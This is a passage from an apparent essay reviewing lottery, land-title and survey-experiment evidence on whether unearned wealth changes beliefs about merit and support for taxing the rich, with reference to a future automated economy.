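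Lottery winners also know where their money came from. Winners in the laboratory often took credit for success when they could not see its cause, but someone who wins a scratch-card prize would struggle to believe that hard work earned it.

### The Swedish lottery study

Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, matched Swedish lottery records to a survey that the government's statistics agency ran in autumn 2016. Most respondents had played Triss, a scratch-card game. Some Triss winners scratch another ticket on television and win between $7,000 and $700,000 or a monthly income for 10 to 50 years. The researchers compared Triss players who had won the same type of prize in the same year. The other respondents had played Kombi, a subscription lottery run by a company that the Social Democratic Party owns. The researchers compared each big Kombi winner with four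 other players of the same sex and age who had bought the same number of tickets.

The invitation did not mention lotteries, so people had no special reason to think of their prize as they answered. The response rate was 69%, and the 3,362 respondents had won a total of $277 million 5 to 22 years earlier. The table shows how their views changed on average for each $100,000 won, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers differ.

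| View | Change per $100,000 (SD) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to capital taxes | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.075 |
| Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 | 0.016 | −0.032 to 0.030 |
| Placing oneself on the political right | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.007 to 0.051 |
| Belief that hard work brings success | −0.028 | 0.018 | −0.063 to 0.007 |

Only the change in opposition to capital taxes is statistically significant. Sweden abolished its taxes on inheritance, wealth and property between 2005 and 2008, and the survey asked about bringing them back. Winners' opposition rose most for the wealth tax (0.057 SD), then for the inheritance tax (0.036 SD) and the property tax (0.030 SD). Their views on taxing income from capital did not change noticeably.

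The amounts at stake may explain the difference. Winners of a $100,000 lump sum had on average about $53,500 more in registered wealth, on which the old wealth tax would have taken up to $803 a year. They also received $1,144 more in capital income in the following year and earned $1,216 less from work, so they owed about $343 more in capital income tax but $365 less in tax on wages. People may also resent a tax bill on what they already own more than a tax that an employer or bank withholds.

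The redistribution measure combined a question about reducing inequality with questions about rural areas, gender equality and a six-hour working day, so it is less informative than its name suggests. Support for reducing inequality fell by 0.021 SD per $100,000, with a standard error of 0.017. That could be due to chance, but a small fall in support for redistribution in the ordinary sense remains possible.

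The effect on attitudes toward capital taxes seems to fade as winners spend their money, though the downward trend could be due to chance. Brännlund and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.108 SD per $100,000 immediately after a win. When they assume that winners spend 5% of the prize each year, they estimate 0.113 SD per $100,000 of remaining wealth. The two estimates are consistent with people opposing capital taxes in proportion to their current taxable wealth.

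An effect of this size could matter for large fortunes. An earlier draft of the study, *The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* (2023), reported that supporters of left-wing and right-wing parties differed by 0.99 SD in their views on capital taxes. If the effect stays proportional to wealth, about $880,000 in remaining winnings would give an average left-wing voter the same views on these taxes as an average right-wing voter. But few prizes were that large, and the estimated effect per $100,000 was somewhat smaller when the researchers left out prizes above $580,000.

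### Did the winners come to believe in hard work?

If people adopt beliefs that justify their wealth, winners should have become more convinced that success comes from hard work. The survey asked how far luck and connections, rather than hard work, determine success in life. Winners moved slightly towards luck. The 95% interval is

−0.028 ± 1.96 × 0.018,

which runs from −0.063 to 0.007. The interval includes zero, so the prizes may have had no effect. It also allows for a modest loss of faith in hard work, but it excludes any increase larger than 0.007 SD per $100,000. If effects are proportional, a $500,000 prize would strengthen the belief by at most 0.035 SD, while increasing opposition to capital taxes by about 0.22 SD.

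This result is an average, so a few winners may still have persuaded themselves that they deserved their prizes. The survey also asked about success in general, not whether winners deserved what they won. A winner could consider her own prize a lucky exception in a world that mostly rewards effort, or believe she deserved it for some reason unrelated to work.

The winners' behaviour suggests they felt entitled to the money. In earlier work on the same lotteries, married winners kept most of the prize for themselves and cut back on paid work more than their spouses did. But a winner, like an heir, can feel entitled to money without believing they deserve it.

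Richer Swedes believe more strongly in hard work. Among respondents who had won little, the belief was 0.042 SD stronger for each additional $10,000 of annual household income. To compare this with the effect of winning, Brännlund and colleagues converted each prize into the yearly income it could provide for 20 years. An additional $10,000 a year from a lottery changed the belief by −0.047 SD, and the two figures are very unlikely to differ by chance. Having more money therefore doesn't seem to explain why richer Swedes believe more in hard work. Perhaps people who believe in it earn more, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, or pay rises and promotions persuade people that effort pays. In either case, people who lived on income from assets would have less reason to hold the belief.

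By contrast, opposition to capital taxes increased by 0.073 SD for each $10,000 of yearly lottery income, compared with 0.035 SD for the same amount of ordinary household income. Self-interest may therefore be enough to explain why wealthy Swedes dislike these taxes, without any role for beliefs about merit.

### Why other lottery studies disagree

Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) found a similar pattern in the United States when they interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern state. Larger prizes made winners more hostile to estate taxes and marginally more hostile to redistribution, but their broader views about economic inequality barely changed. According to a passage quoted in Econlib's *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Ideology?*, only one of four general questions about social stratification, which asked whether people in high positions have special abilities, came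 close to a significant result.

In *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, Powdthavee and Oswald (2014) reported a much broader change in Britain. They used an annual survey of the same people to compare each person's politics after larger and smaller wins. Larger wins moved people towards the Conservative Party and made them more sympathetic to the view that ordinary people already receive a fair share of the nation's wealth.

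Erik Peterson looked up about 1,900 American lottery winners in official voter files rather than surveying them, HuffPost reports. Those with larger prizes were somewhat more likely to register as Republicans, though Brännlund and colleagues note that Peterson found this only among people who had not previously registered with a party.

The four studies differ greatly in how much money people won and how soon afterwards the researchers measured their politics.

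| Study | Sample | Total prize money | Time since winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brännlund and colleagues | 3,362 respondents | $277 million | 5–22 years |
| Doherty and colleagues | 342 winners | $613 million | 2–19 years |
| Peterson | 1,933 prizes | at least $231 million | 1–13 years |
| Powdthavee and Oswald | about 9,000 wins, 541 above £500 | about £2 million | same year |

The British study is the outlier. In their 2023 draft, Brännlund and colleagues estimate that its larger wins averaged only about £2,700, yet these wins moved people to the right by 0.085 SD. If the effect is proportional to the prize, this comes to 1.50 SD per $100,000, nearly 70 times the Swedish estimate of 0.022. The conversion is rough, but it shows that the British data are of little use for detecting modest effects. The standard error on the same scale is about 0.5 SD, so an estimate would have to be around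 1 SD per $100,000 to be statistically significant. A study this imprecise would usually miss an effect of the Swedish size, and any significant estimate would be far too large.

The British respondents had also won more recently, so they had spent less of the money. But adjusting the Swedish results for spending makes the effect on capital taxes less than three times as large. Another possible reason is that the British survey did not record how often people played. Someone who moved to the right and started buying more tickets at about the same time would look like someone whose views had changed because they won.

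Peterson's result depends on how one assumes a prize's effect grows with its size. If each doubling of the prize has the same effect, an additional $100,000 makes the winner of a typical prize about 1.3 percentage points more likely to register as a Republican. If each dollar has the same effect, the figure falls to 0.35 points and could be due to chance. Brännlund and colleagues prefer the second assumption because the first implies that one more dollar matters 170 times as much to someone who won $10,000 as to someone who won $1.7 million. They estimate that $100,000 raises support for Sweden's conventional right-wing parties by about 1.5 points, which is barely statistically significant.

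The studies' findings are most consistent on inheritance taxes. Among Americans who had won the lottery on their own, mostly more than $1 million, each $100,000 in winnings raised support for abolishing the estate tax by about 0.3 percentage points. The increase was 2.3 points among those who had shared a ticket and won less. The comparable Swedish estimate is between 0.2 and 2.3 points, depending on which answers count as opposition to the tax.

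Self-interest would not necessarily turn people against redistribution in general after a windfall. A 30% income tax takes $15,000 from someone who earns $50,000 and $30,000 from someone who earns $100,000, but if the richer person values each dollar half as much, the tax hurts both equally. In Powdthavee and Oswald's model, people want lower taxes as they grow richer only if the value they place on a dollar falls more slowly than this. The effect of self-interest is easier to predict for a wealth tax with an exemption, because a prize can turn someone who would have paid nothing into a taxpayer.

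### Gaining a home or a piece of land

A windfall of property can change people's daily lives more than money in a bank account. In *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky studied squatters near Buenos Aires who became legal owners by luck. Their 2004 draft, *Property Rights and Beliefs*, describes the case in detail.

In 1981 about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland that they thought belonged to the state, but it belonged to thirteen private owners. Three years later the province passed a law to compensate the owners and transfer the land to the squatters. Eight owners accepted, and the families on their land received titles between 1989 and 1991. The other five went to court. When Di Tella and colleagues surveyed the area in 2003, some families had been legal owners for over a decade, while others nearby still had no title because of a lawsuit they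 could not have foreseen.

Among families with titles, 44% said that people can succeed on their own, without the support of a large group, compared with 32% of families without titles. Families with titles were also more likely to think that money is important for happiness (67% versus 49%) and that one can trust other people (41% versus 30%).

In both groups, about three quarters said that people who work hard end up better off than people who don't. After adjusting for differences between the families, Di Tella and colleagues estimated the effect of a title at 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Titles also had no clear effect on whether people wanted the government to tax the rich and give the money to the poor, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The survey could easily have missed a moderate change in either view.

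Even so, the families with titles were more likely than those without to say that people can succeed alone. This is surprising because they had won their land by acting together, and a few squatters on their own would have failed. Di Tella and colleagues suggest that the belief is more convenient for owners, who no longer depend on the group. On this interpretation, luck can change how people think about success without persuading them that the rich worked harder.

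Brännlund and colleagues asked Swedish lottery winners similar questions about trust, money and succeeding without a group, and found no effect of winning. One reason may be that a land title gave the squatters security as well as wealth. Those with titles no longer had to fear eviction, and they invested more in their houses and their children's education. Swedish winners are usually secure already, so a prize mainly adds to their wealth.

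*Does Wealth Reduce Support for Redistribution?* (Andersen, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) compared winners and losers of a housing lottery in Ethiopia. Winners were less likely to mention luck as a cause of economic success and more likely to attribute poverty to people's character. They were also less willing to tax homeowners, but the 2023 published version reports no effect on their general views about redistribution or inequality.

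Winning a lottery gave the winners no honest reason to think luck less important than before, and Andersen and colleagues see the change in their beliefs as self-serving. The change is the best evidence from these windfalls that people revise their beliefs to suit their wealth, and it conflicts with the Swedish result. A home may change how people see themselves more than cash does, particularly in a poor country. The new owners may also have compared themselves with different neighbours, or found it easier to blame the poor for poverty once they were less exposed to it. But their new beliefs did not make them oppose redistribution in general.

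Changing the rules of ownership may also change what people consider fair. *How Property Shapes Distributional Preferences* reports an experiment with people affected by a land reform that made land allocation more like a market. The reform made participants more accepting of inequality caused by luck, but not of inequality caused by merit. Participants seem to have changed their principle, as replacement predicts. A new belief about how people get rich is unlikely to explain the result, because the experiment itself determined whether luck or merit caused the inequality. If secure private property makes people more accepting of inequality caused by luck, an economy based on ownership could reinforce that acceptance, at least among people who own something.

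### Inheritances and cash payments

Inherited money is also unearned, but it isn't distributed at random. People who inherit fortunes have rich parents, who may also have given them an expensive education, useful contacts and their own political opinions. Many heirs expect the money for decades, so their views may adjust long before they receive it. Surveys taken just before and just after a parent's death could miss most of the effect.

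Comparing twins removes much of the influence of family background. Brännlund and colleagues found that the political differences between richer and poorer Swedes were substantially smaller within pairs of twins. Among identical twins, however, the richer one still tended to oppose capital taxes more. The views of the rich therefore seem to come partly from their families and partly from their own wealth. Twin comparisons reveal little about the effect of inheriting a fortune, because twins usually inherit similar amounts.

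For a child, a parent's lottery win resembles a random inheritance. Brännlund and colleagues followed more than 90,000 children of Swedish lottery players into adulthood and found that a parent's prize did not make them more likely to vote or run for office. The survey about taxes and hard work went only to the players, so it cannot show whether the prizes changed the children's beliefs about who deserves to be rich.

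Regular cash payments resemble the dividends people might receive in an automated economy, but the best-known results are about voting. Brännlund and colleagues cite a study of payments from a casino on a Native American reservation, which did not change whether adult recipients voted but increased voting among children from poor families once they grew up. In a Finnish basic income experiment, recipients became more likely to vote, which the researchers attributed to stronger social ties and trust rather than the money itself.

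Owners' opposition to taxes would carry more weight if wealth also made them more politically active. In Sweden, $100,000 in lottery winnings raised turnout in national elections by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.24. But Geys and Sørensen (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout*, found that Norwegians who won a lottery in the years just before an election were more likely to vote. Swedish turnout is about 90%, which leaves less room for an increase.

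### Opposing a tax without having earned the money

The Swedish winners became more opposed to taxes on wealth but no more convinced that success comes from hard work. They may have opposed these taxes because a wealth tax would make them poorer, or because people often value a thing more once they own it. They may also have thought that a prize won under the rules is rightfully theirs.

In Harrs and Sterba's formula, a prize could change a voter's adjustment for self-interest without changing the tax rate she considers fair. A shareholder in an automated economy might likewise accept that she did nothing to produce her dividends and still oppose taxing them. She would need a new argument against the tax only if she had to persuade someone else.

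Most voters in such an economy would own little, and redistribution would depend on whether they were willing to tax what other people gained through luck. Americans appear to favour surprisingly low taxes on lottery winners. In a survey reported in Washington Monthly, they thought on average that a winner should pay 15% tax on a jackpot. Republicans suggested 14% and Democrats 17%, and it made little difference whether the jackpot was $1 million or $100 million. In an earlier survey about ordinary high incomes, people suggested an average rate of 37% for those who received $750,000 or $1 million.

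If people judged income only by whether someone had earned it, they should have wanted to tax the jackpot more heavily. The two surveys asked different questions, so wording may partly explain the gap between 15% and 37%. People may also see a jackpot as a one-time event, or imagine winning it themselves. Lottery players also choose to gamble, so some people may think winners are entitled to their prizes. Robot owners could not rely on this last reason, because people without savings never had the chance to take the same gamble.

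### A few winners in an economy that still runs on work

Most of the Swedish winners went on living much as before. Spread over 20 years, a $100,000 prize provides about $6,000 a year, enough to move a household up by less than one tenth of the income distribution. The average winner of that amount earned only about $1,200 less from work in the following year. She was still a worker among other workers, and she had probably formed her political views long before she won.

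A lottery winner also learns nothing new about how other people become rich. A nurse who wins $300,000 still sees doctors earning more than porters and colleagues winning promotions, so she has little reason to change her mind about hard work. Under full automation, she would see that hardly anyone's income depended on work any more. The stable beliefs of Swedish winners are therefore poor evidence that beliefs would stay stable in that economy. They are better evidence about whether people change their beliefs to flatter themselves, because the winners had a reason to do so and apparently did not.

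But the motive was weak, because few people ask a lottery winner to defend her prize and no political party depends on her answer. Owners who received most of a country's income would face constant demands to share it. They could also afford to fund a public defence of their position and could borrow arguments from one another.

A windfall that reaches a whole community can also affect politics in ways that individual prizes do not. In the Spanish Christmas lottery, winners tend to live near one another, and a lucky province can receive prizes worth up to 3% of its annual output. A study that Brännlund and colleagues cite found that voters in winning provinces became more likely to support the governing party, although the government had nothing to do with the draw. If automation made a country much richer, voters might reward the government and be less inclined to ask whether the owners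 deserved their share.

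## Surveys on why people are rich and what information changes

Few voters will ever win a fortune, so if automation changed their politics, it would do so partly by changing their beliefs about how other people get rich. Surveys measure how closely these beliefs correlate with support for redistribution, and experiments test whether new information about the rich changes both.

### Beliefs about wealth and support for redistribution

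Fong (2001), in *Social preferences, self-interest, and the demand for redistribution*, used a 1998 Gallup survey to study how Americans explain wealth and poverty. People who put more weight on luck or lack of opportunity wanted more redistribution than people who credited things within a person's control, such as willingness to work hard.

Fong found that beliefs had a surprisingly large influence, which missing measures of self-interest could not explain. Self-interest was a possible explanation because a poor person may blame bad luck and also want transfers that she would receive. Isaksson and Lindskog's *Preferences for redistribution* (2009) found that both beliefs and self-interest mattered across 25 countries, and the 60-country fairness survey later found a similar connection.

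The connection between belief in merit and support for redistribution seems to depend on income. *The relevance of meritocratic beliefs for redistributive preferences increases with income* (Pañeda-Fernández, Kamphorst and colleagues, 2026) combined a cross-national survey with a game that manipulated players' incomes and how fair the game seemed. In both, richer people's support for redistribution depended on whether they thought rewards followed merit, while poorer people wanted more redistribution regardless. Belief in merit may therefore help explain why the rich do not support more redistribution, but not why many poor people accept inequality.

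Answers also depend on how the question is worded. The International Social Survey Programme asks how important hard work, a wealthy family and other factors are "for getting ahead in life". People rate each factor separately, so they can call all of them essential. A nurse may think that hard work is essential to becoming a ward manager and still think that billionaires owe their fortunes to family and luck. This may be why hard work scores highly in that survey but ranked near the bottom in the 60-country survey, where people explained why the rich are richer than the poor. In Fong's Gallup data, about 42% of Americans gave different kinds of explanation for wealth and for poverty.

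People's attitudes toward taxes and the rich could also shape their beliefs about how the rich got their money. Someone who dislikes taxes may find it convenient to believe the rich worked for their money, and someone who resents the rich may prefer to doubt it. Dolan (2026), in *Left-leaning support for redistribution stems from perceived unfairness rather than malicious envy*, reports on a study that found support for taxing the wealthy had more to do with a belief that extreme wealth is not strictly earned than with envy.

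The reward experiment in *Misperceiving economic success* offers some evidence that beliefs affect judgements, but its estimate is right only if the rewards changed how much inequality people accepted solely by changing their beliefs about effort. Cassar and Klein found that losers favoured other losers partly out of sympathy or hostility, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

### Does inequality strengthen belief in merit?

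Mijs (2019), in *The paradox of inequality*, found that people in more unequal countries believed more strongly in merit. If people believed less in merit as incomes grew further apart, we would expect the reverse. He analysed answers about hard work from 49,383 people in 23 mostly Western countries, collected between 1987 and 2012. He scored belief in hard work from 0 to 100 and measured inequality with the Gini index, also from 0 to 100. Each additional Gini point was associated with a belief score 0.58 points higher. This amounts to a difference of about 12 points in the score between a country as unequal as the United States and one as equal as Austria.

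Mijs suggests that as inequality grows, people underestimate how much money and connections contribute to it, because rich and poor people see less of each other's lives. They increasingly live in different neighbourhoods, attend different schools and marry within their own circles.

The pattern has other possible explanations. In Alesina and Angeletos's model, voters who believe that effort determines income choose low taxes, which make income depend more on effort. People may also come to see whatever inequality they live with as deserved, because they want to think the world is fair. A shared history could also matter, since every observation in Mijs's data with a Gini above 38 comes from Australia, New Zealand or the United States.

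The evidence on changes over time is weaker. When inequality rose within a country between surveys, belief in hard work fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. Poland's score rose from 38 to 82 between the first two surveys while its Gini barely rose, from 24.3 to 25.0, so the end of communism is a likelier cause than inequality. In Australia, the Gini fell from 42.0 to 31.4 between 1992 and 2009, yet the score rose from 80 to 87. Mijs's claim that rising inequality strengthens the belief therefore depends on a comparison of generations, in which people who grew up with rising inequality believed more strongly in merit.

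Ehmes and Gangl (2026), in *The paradox of inequality that isn't*, used three decades of surveys from 39 rich democracies and did not find Mijs's pattern. Belief in merit was no stronger in more unequal countries, and when inequality rose within a country, that belief fell moderately and the share of sceptics grew.

Goethe University Frankfurt's *Social Inequality Harms the Foundations of Society* (2026) attributes the disagreement mainly to social mobility. Mijs compared people who had moved up or down to a similar extent, while Ehmes and Gangl considered only people's current position. This difference can reverse the result. Suppose 60% of people in an equal country have moved up, and they score 80 for belief in merit while everyone else scores 60, for an average of 72. In an unequal country, only 40% have moved up, but they score 82 and everyone else scores 62, for an average of 70. Belief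 in merit is higher in the unequal country among people with the same mobility, but lower overall.

The population average is the better guide to what voters would think, so Ehmes and Gangl's result somewhat supports the prediction that acceptance would fall. But both studies measure how unequal incomes are, not whether they come from work or ownership.

### Telling people about inequality and mobility

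In an information experiment, researchers give facts to a randomly chosen part of a sample and then ask everyone the same questions. *What do people value in equality?* (Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues, 2025) reviews many of these experiments. In them, people usually correct their beliefs, but their support for redistribution changes little, or changes only in some groups.

In 2015 Ilyana Kuziemko and co-authors published an experiment in which they told Americans how unequal incomes were. Participants became more concerned about inequality, but most of their policy views hardly changed. They also came to trust the government less, apparently because they blamed politicians for letting inequality grow.

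Alberto Alesina, Stefanie Stantcheva and Edoardo Teso studied social mobility in the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Sweden. They reported in 2018 that Americans were too optimistic about a poor child's chance of becoming rich and Europeans too pessimistic. Pessimistic information about mobility increased support for redistribution only among people on the left. People on the right may already have thought the government would make things worse, or may have cared less about unequal chances.

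These experiments did not directly tell people that the rich owed their wealth to something other than work. A Chinese experiment by Ren Mu came closer. People who learned how concentrated wealth was became more likely to think income depends on family background rather than hard work, but their demand for redistribution did not rise significantly.

### Nine thousand Americans and five billionaires

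Perez-Truglia and Yusof (2024), in *Billionaire Superstar*, asked 9,013 Americans about one of five billionaires: Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg or Michael Bloomberg. They randomly chose some participants to receive one of these kinds of information:

- **Luxury:** a picture and description of one of the billionaire's homes, such as Gates's $130 million mansion.
- **Luck:** evidence that something besides honest hard work had mattered, such as an interview in which Bezos credits luck, or an article arguing that Gates stole the idea for Microsoft.
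- **Earnings:** the billionaire's income beside a typical American's. Gates made about $348,000 for every hour of the year, compared with $7.
- **Tax rate:** an estimate that the 25 richest Americans pay 16% of their income in tax, while a typical American pays 21%.
- **Loopholes:** the tax rates, plus an explanation of how billionaires borrow against their shares and use companies in tax havens.

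Participants knew little about these facts beforehand. Only 3.3% guessed the home's value to within 5%, and 0.8% guessed the billionaire's earnings that closely. Participants tended to underestimate the home's price and overestimate the tax rate.

Everyone then chose a tax rate for income above $10 million. Those given no information chose 42.5% on average, not far above the actual top rate of 37%. All participants also answered questions about related policies, such as a wealth tax, and could sign a petition or direct a donation. The table shows how each kind of information changed the answers. Asterisks mark changes that could easily be due to chance.

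| Information | Change in belief | Preferred top tax rate | Support for related policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury | Median guess of home's value up $9 million | +2.0 points | +0.08 SD |
| Luck | Credit for honest hard work down 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 6 | −0.1 points* | +0.02 SD* |
| Earnings | Median guess of hourly earnings up $401,000 | +1.9 points | +0.02 SD* |
| Tax rate | Average guess of tax rate down 5.5 points | −3.9 points | −0.11 SD |
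| Loopholes (added to tax rate) | Belief in tax abuse up 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 | +0.5 points* | +0.08 SD |

Perez-Truglia and Yusof also asked 81 experts, mostly professors, to predict the results. On average, the experts expected every kind of information to raise the preferred tax rate by roughly 5 to 10 points. Information about tax rates lowered it instead, and the experts' predictions for the other kinds of information were far too high.

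The luck result matters most for desert. Participants gave the billionaire less credit for hard work, respected him less and thought he deserved his wealth less, but did not want to tax him more. Luxury raised support for taxes without making people think noticeably worse of him. People's opinion of a rich man thus had surprisingly little to do with how much they wanted to tax him.

Perez-Truglia and Yusof suggest that real success seems to mix luck with skill, work and opportunity, so evidence of luck does not cancel a billionaire's claim to their wealth as it would if they had won it on a coin toss. The information also included an accusation that Gates stole an idea, which concerns dishonesty rather than luck, although that too should have made people more in favor of taxing him.

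The tax information may have backfired because people judge a new tax against the current one. Someone who thinks billionaires pay 25% might ask for 35%. If she learns that they pay 16%, then 35% would more than double their taxes, and she may settle for 28%. She may still believe more strongly than before that billionaires pay too little, as participants did. Similarly, in a study by the political scientist Kris-Stella Trump that Mijs cites, Swedes and Americans considered a larger income gap acceptable after learning how unequal incomes were.

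About a month later, most effects were roughly half their original size, but the effect of earnings on preferred tax rates had disappeared. The sample leaned left, with 50% Democrats and 18% Republicans, though the researchers found no clear difference between the parties.

### Family background and luck in Germany

Stumpf and Uebelmesser (2025), in *Preferences for Wealth Redistribution*, distinguished being born into a rich family from other kinds of luck. They asked 727 German participants whether a one-time 10% wealth tax should apply to each of four people who owned more than €1 million. Each person came from a rich or a poor family, and had either worked hard or got lucky. The figures below, calculated from the study's estimates, give the share in favour of the tax.

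| | Worked hard | Got lucky |
|---|---|---|
| Poor family | 37.0% | 41.5% |
| Rich family | 48.6% | 55.9% |

Support for the tax rose by 11.6 points when the money came from a rich family and by 4.5 points when it came from luck. When both applied, support rose by only slightly more than the sum of the two effects. More than a fifth of participants clearly favoured the tax wherever the money came from.

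The descriptions were short, and people may have added details of their own. They probably assumed that someone from a rich family had inherited money, and they may also have thought that a person with rich relatives could better afford the tax. "Got lucky" could mean anything from a lottery win to a well-timed business deal.

Luck increased support for taxation here but not in the American study, perhaps because of how the choice was presented. The Germans saw all four cases on one page, always in the same order, which made the differences obvious. They could also tax the lucky millionaire and spare the hard-working one. The Americans had to set a single rate for everyone with a very high income, as governments usually must. A voter may be willing to tax a lucky person more but reluctant to raise a tax that also falls on people she thinks worked for their money.

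A taxpayer's rich family mattered more to poorer participants, raising support by 17.4 points among the poorest 40% and by 7.7 points among everyone else. Pañeda-Fernández and colleagues found that beliefs about merit matter less to the poor, which seems to conflict with this result, but they studied beliefs about society as a whole, while the German participants judged particular taxpayers. A poor voter may want redistribution however fair she thinks society is, and still have firm views about who should pay first.

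If these results carried over to automation, an heir to AI shares would face more calls for taxation than a lucky investor from a poor family. Stumpf and Uebelmesser cite a similar result from a 2023 experiment by David Hope and colleagues, in which drawing attention to inherited wealth among top earners increased support for taxing their income.

### Lucky fortunes in China

Chen, Huang and Mo (2023) tested whether Chinese people object to fortunes that come more from luck than from effort in *Not My Money to Touch*, using a 2021 survey of 2,500 adults. One group of 250 read about three typical ways to get rich during China's shift from central planning to a market economy: buying and selling homes as prices rose, inheriting a parent's company, and receiving compensation when the government demolished a house.

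The stories reduced overall support for redistribution by nearly 0.1 standard deviations compared with a group of 300 who read nothing. Readers became less willing to tax the rich and less convinced that the government should narrow the gap. Their support for helping the poor did not fall significantly, except among those who felt little economic pressure.

Someone who simply believes that rewards should follow merit would be expected to react the other way. In a smaller survey in 2022, Chen and colleagues asked 360 people to judge these and other ways of making ten million yuan. People recognised the role of luck, and thought the three kinds of fortune were about as fair as a lottery prize, much less fair than a self-made factory owner's fortune, and much fairer than money from corruption.

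Chen and colleagues suggest that people compare market luck with the system it replaced, in which opportunities depended on political rank and on whether someone was born in the city or the countryside. This fits earlier national surveys from 2004, 2009 and 2014, in which people who thought the rich had better opportunities "from the start" were more likely to want the government to reduce inequality, while people who attributed wealth to coming from a rich family were not. Chen and colleagues take unequal opportunities to mean mainly the household registration system, which gives people in rural areas worse access to schools, health care and jobs.

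A simpler explanation is that readers may have recognised neighbours or themselves in a family whose old house made them rich, and so thought of "the rich" as less remote. The result is also fragile. The study compared eight groups on four measures, so one or two differences could have looked significant by chance. Another 250 people read the same stories along with facts about taxes, and their support for redistribution did not fall significantly.

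If the explanation about the old system is right, people might accept AI fortunes made by luck as long as everyone seemed to have a chance to make one. They would be less tolerant if the fortunes seemed to belong to a closed group. The second case is closer to the economy Trammell and Patel describe, in which heirs and early owners hold nearly everything.

### Why policy views change less than beliefs

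Someone may decide that the rich do not deserve their money and still not support redistribution. A common explanation is that they do not trust the government with the money. In a follow-up described by Grimalda and colleagues, Kuziemko and her co-authors reminded people of lobbying and the Wall Street bailout, and trust in government and support for redistribution fell. Support for the minimum wage did not fall, perhaps because employers pay it directly.

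However, restoring trust does not seem to reverse the effect. In three American experiments, Kyle Peyton increased trust, sometimes by a large amount, without significantly changing support for redistribution. Daniel Devine found the same in four British experiments and 19 years of Swiss data. Trust alone doesn't give people a reason to want a policy, even though distrust may give them a reason to reject one.

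People may also prefer a different remedy for inequality. The sociologist Leslie McCall argues that Americans have wanted less inequality for decades but favour better opportunities and fairer pay over taxes and transfers. Responses to the loophole information fit this pattern. The information did not raise the tax rate people preferred, but it increased support for a minimum tax on the richest households and a new international tax on large companies, which would be harder to avoid.

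Weak information is another possibility. Participants in the billionaire study clearly absorbed what they read, but the luck information lowered their belief in hard work by only 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 6. From the published result, the margin of error allows for an increase of up to about 1.8 points in the preferred tax rate. If the effect were proportional, someone who went from one end of the scale to the other might want a tax rate as much as 12 points higher:

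1.8 × (6 ÷ 0.9) = 12.

The experiment rules out the large immediate effect that experts predicted, but a complete change of mind could still have a substantial effect. Years of living in an economy where hardly anyone works could change beliefs far more than a newspaper article does.

Fairness principles also limit the effect of information about luck, which should sway only meritocrats. Suppose that 38% of Americans are meritocrats, as Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden estimated, and that learning about a billionaire's luck makes each of them want a tax rate 5 points higher. The average would then rise by only 1.9 points, close to the largest increase consistent with the billionaire study. Grimalda and colleagues found that 38.7% object mainly to unequal opportunities, while 35.2% are libertarians and 25.6% are egalitarians. Fairness principles could therefore explain much of the gap between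 beliefs and policy views, but not why the average effect was so close to zero.

Finally, redistribution involves recipients as well as taxpayers. In an experiment that Grimalda and colleagues describe, Americans decided how much of a real entrepreneur's money to give to a person with a low income. They gave 3.7 percentage points less if the recipient worked under six hours a day, and 2.1 points less if the entrepreneur worked more than ten hours. Whether the entrepreneur had founded the firm made little difference. Someone who learns that a billionaire was lucky may still oppose redistribution because she thinks the poor do not work hard enough. Full automation would weaken that objection, since people could hardly be blamed for not working if there were no jobs.

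## What the rich and the future rich accept

Rich people can influence redistribution in ways that most voters cannot. They fund political campaigns, decide what their employees earn and often hold office. Cohn, Jessen and colleagues point out in *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?* (2019) that two out of three members of the US House of Representatives were millionaires. If elites stopped believing that the rich had earned their money, policy could change even if most voters' opinions did not.

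Evidence on how far elites control policy is mixed. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) cites an American study in which government policy closely followed the preferences of business groups and the richest tenth, but did not correlate with those of the average citizen. Studies in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands also found that elites had disproportionate influence. But Maréchal, Cohn and Yusof (2024) compared 93 countries and found that the preferences of the lower socioeconomic group best predicted how much a country redistributed, contrary to experts' expectations.

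These findings may be compatible. A country where poor people want generous pensions may provide them, while its rich still defeat a wealth tax. Poor people may also have come to like the policies they grew up with, in which case their preferences would predict policy without causing it.

Researchers also differ in whom they count as elite. Some study the richest 20%, 5% or 1% of a population. American households enter the richest 20% at an income of about $160,000, so that group includes many people who live on salaries and own no fortune. Other researchers study law and business students, who have little money yet but are likely to become powerful.

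### The richest 5% of Americans

*Wealthy Americans and redistribution* (Cohn, Jessen and colleagues, 2023) reports the final version of an experiment with 465 people from the richest 5% and 417 from the rest of the population. Households counted as rich if they had an annual income above $250,000 or at least $1 million in financial assets. Participants acted as impartial spectators in versions of the luck and merit treatments that Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden used. In a third treatment, performance decided the outcome, but each worker's score had a 20% chance of dropping to zero.

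The 2019 draft gives the average amount that each group moved to the worse-paid worker, from which one can calculate accepted inequality.

| What decided pay | Accepted inequality, top 5% | Accepted inequality, others | Equal splits, top 5% | Equal splits, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 0.27 | 0.15 | 70% | 80% |
| Performance and some luck | 0.45 | 0.34 | 28% | 38% |
| Performance | 0.52 | 0.47 | 9% | 18% |

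The rich accepted more inequality in every version, though the difference could be due to chance when performance decided pay. The difference looks largest when luck decided pay, but the data are also consistent with it being the same in all three versions.

By the usual definitions, 25% of the rich were libertarians, compared with 12% of everyone else. Another 9% of the rich were egalitarians, compared with 18% of everyone else, and about 60% of each group were meritocrats. Most rich Americans therefore objected to inequality caused by a lottery, at least when the money belonged to strangers.

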